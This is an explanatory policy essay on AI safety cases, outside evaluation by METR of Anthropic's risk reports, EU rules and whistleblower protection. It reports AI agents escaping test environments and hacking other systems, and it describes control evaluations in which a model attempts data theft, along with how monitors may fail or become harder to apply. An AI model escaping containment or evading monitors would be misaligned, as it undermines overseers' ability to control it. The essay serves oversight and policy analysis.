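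The first cases may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, a company could have to report to the Commission on the model it sells but not on a more capable one it is still testing.

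### Proposals for AI safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, were early to argue that developers should have to do more than follow a framework. They proposed borrowing the safety case from industries such as offshore drilling. A safety case would have four parts: an objective, an argument that the model meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope. For example, the objective might be that a chatbot adds almost nothing to the chance of a biological attack. The argument might be that a beginner could not get useful instructions from it, and the evidence would be trials with beginners. The scope would limit the conclusion to one version of the model with its filters switched on.

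The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since worked with other researchers on what such arguments could look like. The simplest is an inability argument, which works only while a model fails the relevant tests. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues list the ways a model might help a hacker, choose test tasks to represent each one, and argue that a model that fails the tasks cannot give serious help.

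In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) suppose that a model working inside an AI company may be trying to steal data, and ask whether the company's safeguards would stop it. Testers make the model attempt the theft in a copy of its working environment and measure how often it succeeds. To rely on that success rate, the company must show that the testers got the model to try as well as it could, that the safeguards work equally well in real use, and that it extrapolated cautiously. The method resembles planting errors in a credit officer's queue, except that the overseer being tested is mostly software.

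These are sketches and templates, so a regulator that demanded a full safety case now would have little to compare it with. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers begin with broad principles, have regulators closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. It recommends making the law more specific as people learn which practices work. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

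Those assumptions still look right, but lawmakers have followed the first part of the advice more readily than the rest. Britain's bank regulator also had broad principles before 2008, but it didn't watch Northern Rock closely. It makes sense to start with specific rules where no more research is needed, so a numerical limit on acceptable risk will have to wait. The EU code already sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents, giving a company two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

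### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's series of risk reports is the closest public equivalent to an AI safety case. The October 2025 pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

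The report supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly. The next three concern the models' aims: the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low, Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations is low. The fifth and sixth are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

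Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

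A conclusion that risk is low may not hold for the next model if it depends on the current model being unable to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being secretly misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the next model has a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 1 in 50. Companies and regulators would then have to base their confidence on the estimates for misalignment and safeguards, which METR found poorly supported.

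The public version of the risk report leaves out some examples that METR saw in the internal one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but made no cuts to it. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report and could not check it against the company's systems.

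One failure that Anthropic did disclose shows why such checks matter. The company had filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, much as the fault at Citigroup's trading firm disabled the alarm that would have reported it. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Even so, for eleven months the company's safeguards did not match what a reader of its framework would have expected.

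METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found that this was not established by the company's evidence, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In November, METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

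Under the offshore model, a regulator would have sent all three documents back, because an assessor who says "you are probably right, but you haven't shown it" is refusing the safety case. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting criticism that its rivals could avoid, but METR has no power to refuse a report, so Anthropic could publish all three and keep its models in use whatever the reviewers thought of the argument.

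### Who may judge the evidence

How much an outside assessor learns, and can publish, has depended on terms agreed with each company. METR worked on these terms in three assessments in 2026:

| Assessment | Access | Company's power over the text | What the company cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' hacking incident, August | Six days on site, seven agreed questions | Redaction | Nothing important to the conclusions |
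| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which adds that METR took no payment. The last comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but cuts to the report keep readers from checking most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors. That is a legitimate worry, and a government inspector could see such evidence without publishing it. A private assessor whose main power is publicity loses much of it when it has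 to leave out the evidence.

The EU code is stricter in one respect, because it requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers generally cannot hold up publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. But these rules cover only testing a model from the outside, and METR's most useful discoveries came from internal documents.

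Access at Anthropic has since improved. Since October, six METR staff have had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The November assessment shows that redaction rights can still matter a great deal when the company has no veto.

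In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw, and employs people who are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. The two organizations also have professional ties, as when Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

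The complaint that outside assessors lack authority is stronger than the complaint that they are too close to the industry. Very few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of those people have worked at an AI company or know someone who does. METR's record doesn't suggest that such ties have made it lenient. British offshore assessors have a similar problem, since the industry knows more than they do, but they have legal backing.

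Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt about audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards. By contrast, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts and found that between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. Both can be true, because an audit can check that a model's filters are switched on even if nobody can yet measure its intentions.

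### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had led the work on the control safety case described above. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were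 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company with secrets worth billions needs rules to protect them, and may enforce those rules against safety staff too. Either way, an engineer still at the company who has noticed a weak monitor now has a reason to ask a lawyer before mentioning it to METR.

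Existing protections are a poor fit for staff who talk privately to a non-profit evaluator. SB 53 doesn't cover these conversations, because it protects safety staff who report a danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to deal with it. The EU code probably doesn't cover them either. It says a company shows a healthy culture when it does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities. If lawmakers want private assessors to do an inspector's job, they need to protect the people who tip them off, as the case of the sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant suggests.

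### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed putting this into law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

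The power to block training would answer much of Gyges's objection, because an evaluator's bad report could then have consequences that the company does not control. It would also bring AI regulation closer to the offshore regime, where running a platform without an accepted safety case is a crime. The waiting period is a precise rule that an inspector could easily check, but it would do little unless somebody examined the model during those weeks.

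David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing large companies of asking for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The charge has some merit, since evaluators, testing and months of delay are easier to bear for a company that is already ahead. But the proposed power to block training would first affect the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Critics who want stricter rules are suspicious for a different reason. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing. A federal law with evaluators but no clear power to act on what they find could leave Americans with less protection than SB 53 gives them.

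### When evidence becomes harder to get

Models are also becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This weakens the evidence about whether a model is safe, and the legal effect depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that its model is safe enough, it has to stop or find another argument, even if the model is no more dangerous than the last one. Weaker evidence protects the developer if a regulator must instead show that the developer broke its duty.

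The EU code puts the burden on the developer but also lets the developer decide whether it has met that burden. The AI Office could use two of the code's provisions. A company must report changes that affect how well its safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. The company must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for proceeding would no longer hold. The office could press companies to include a measurable condition, such as a monitor catching fewer than 80% of the harmful actions that testers plant. A company that fell below its own threshold would then have to update its safety report, and would find it hard to argue that nothing had changed.
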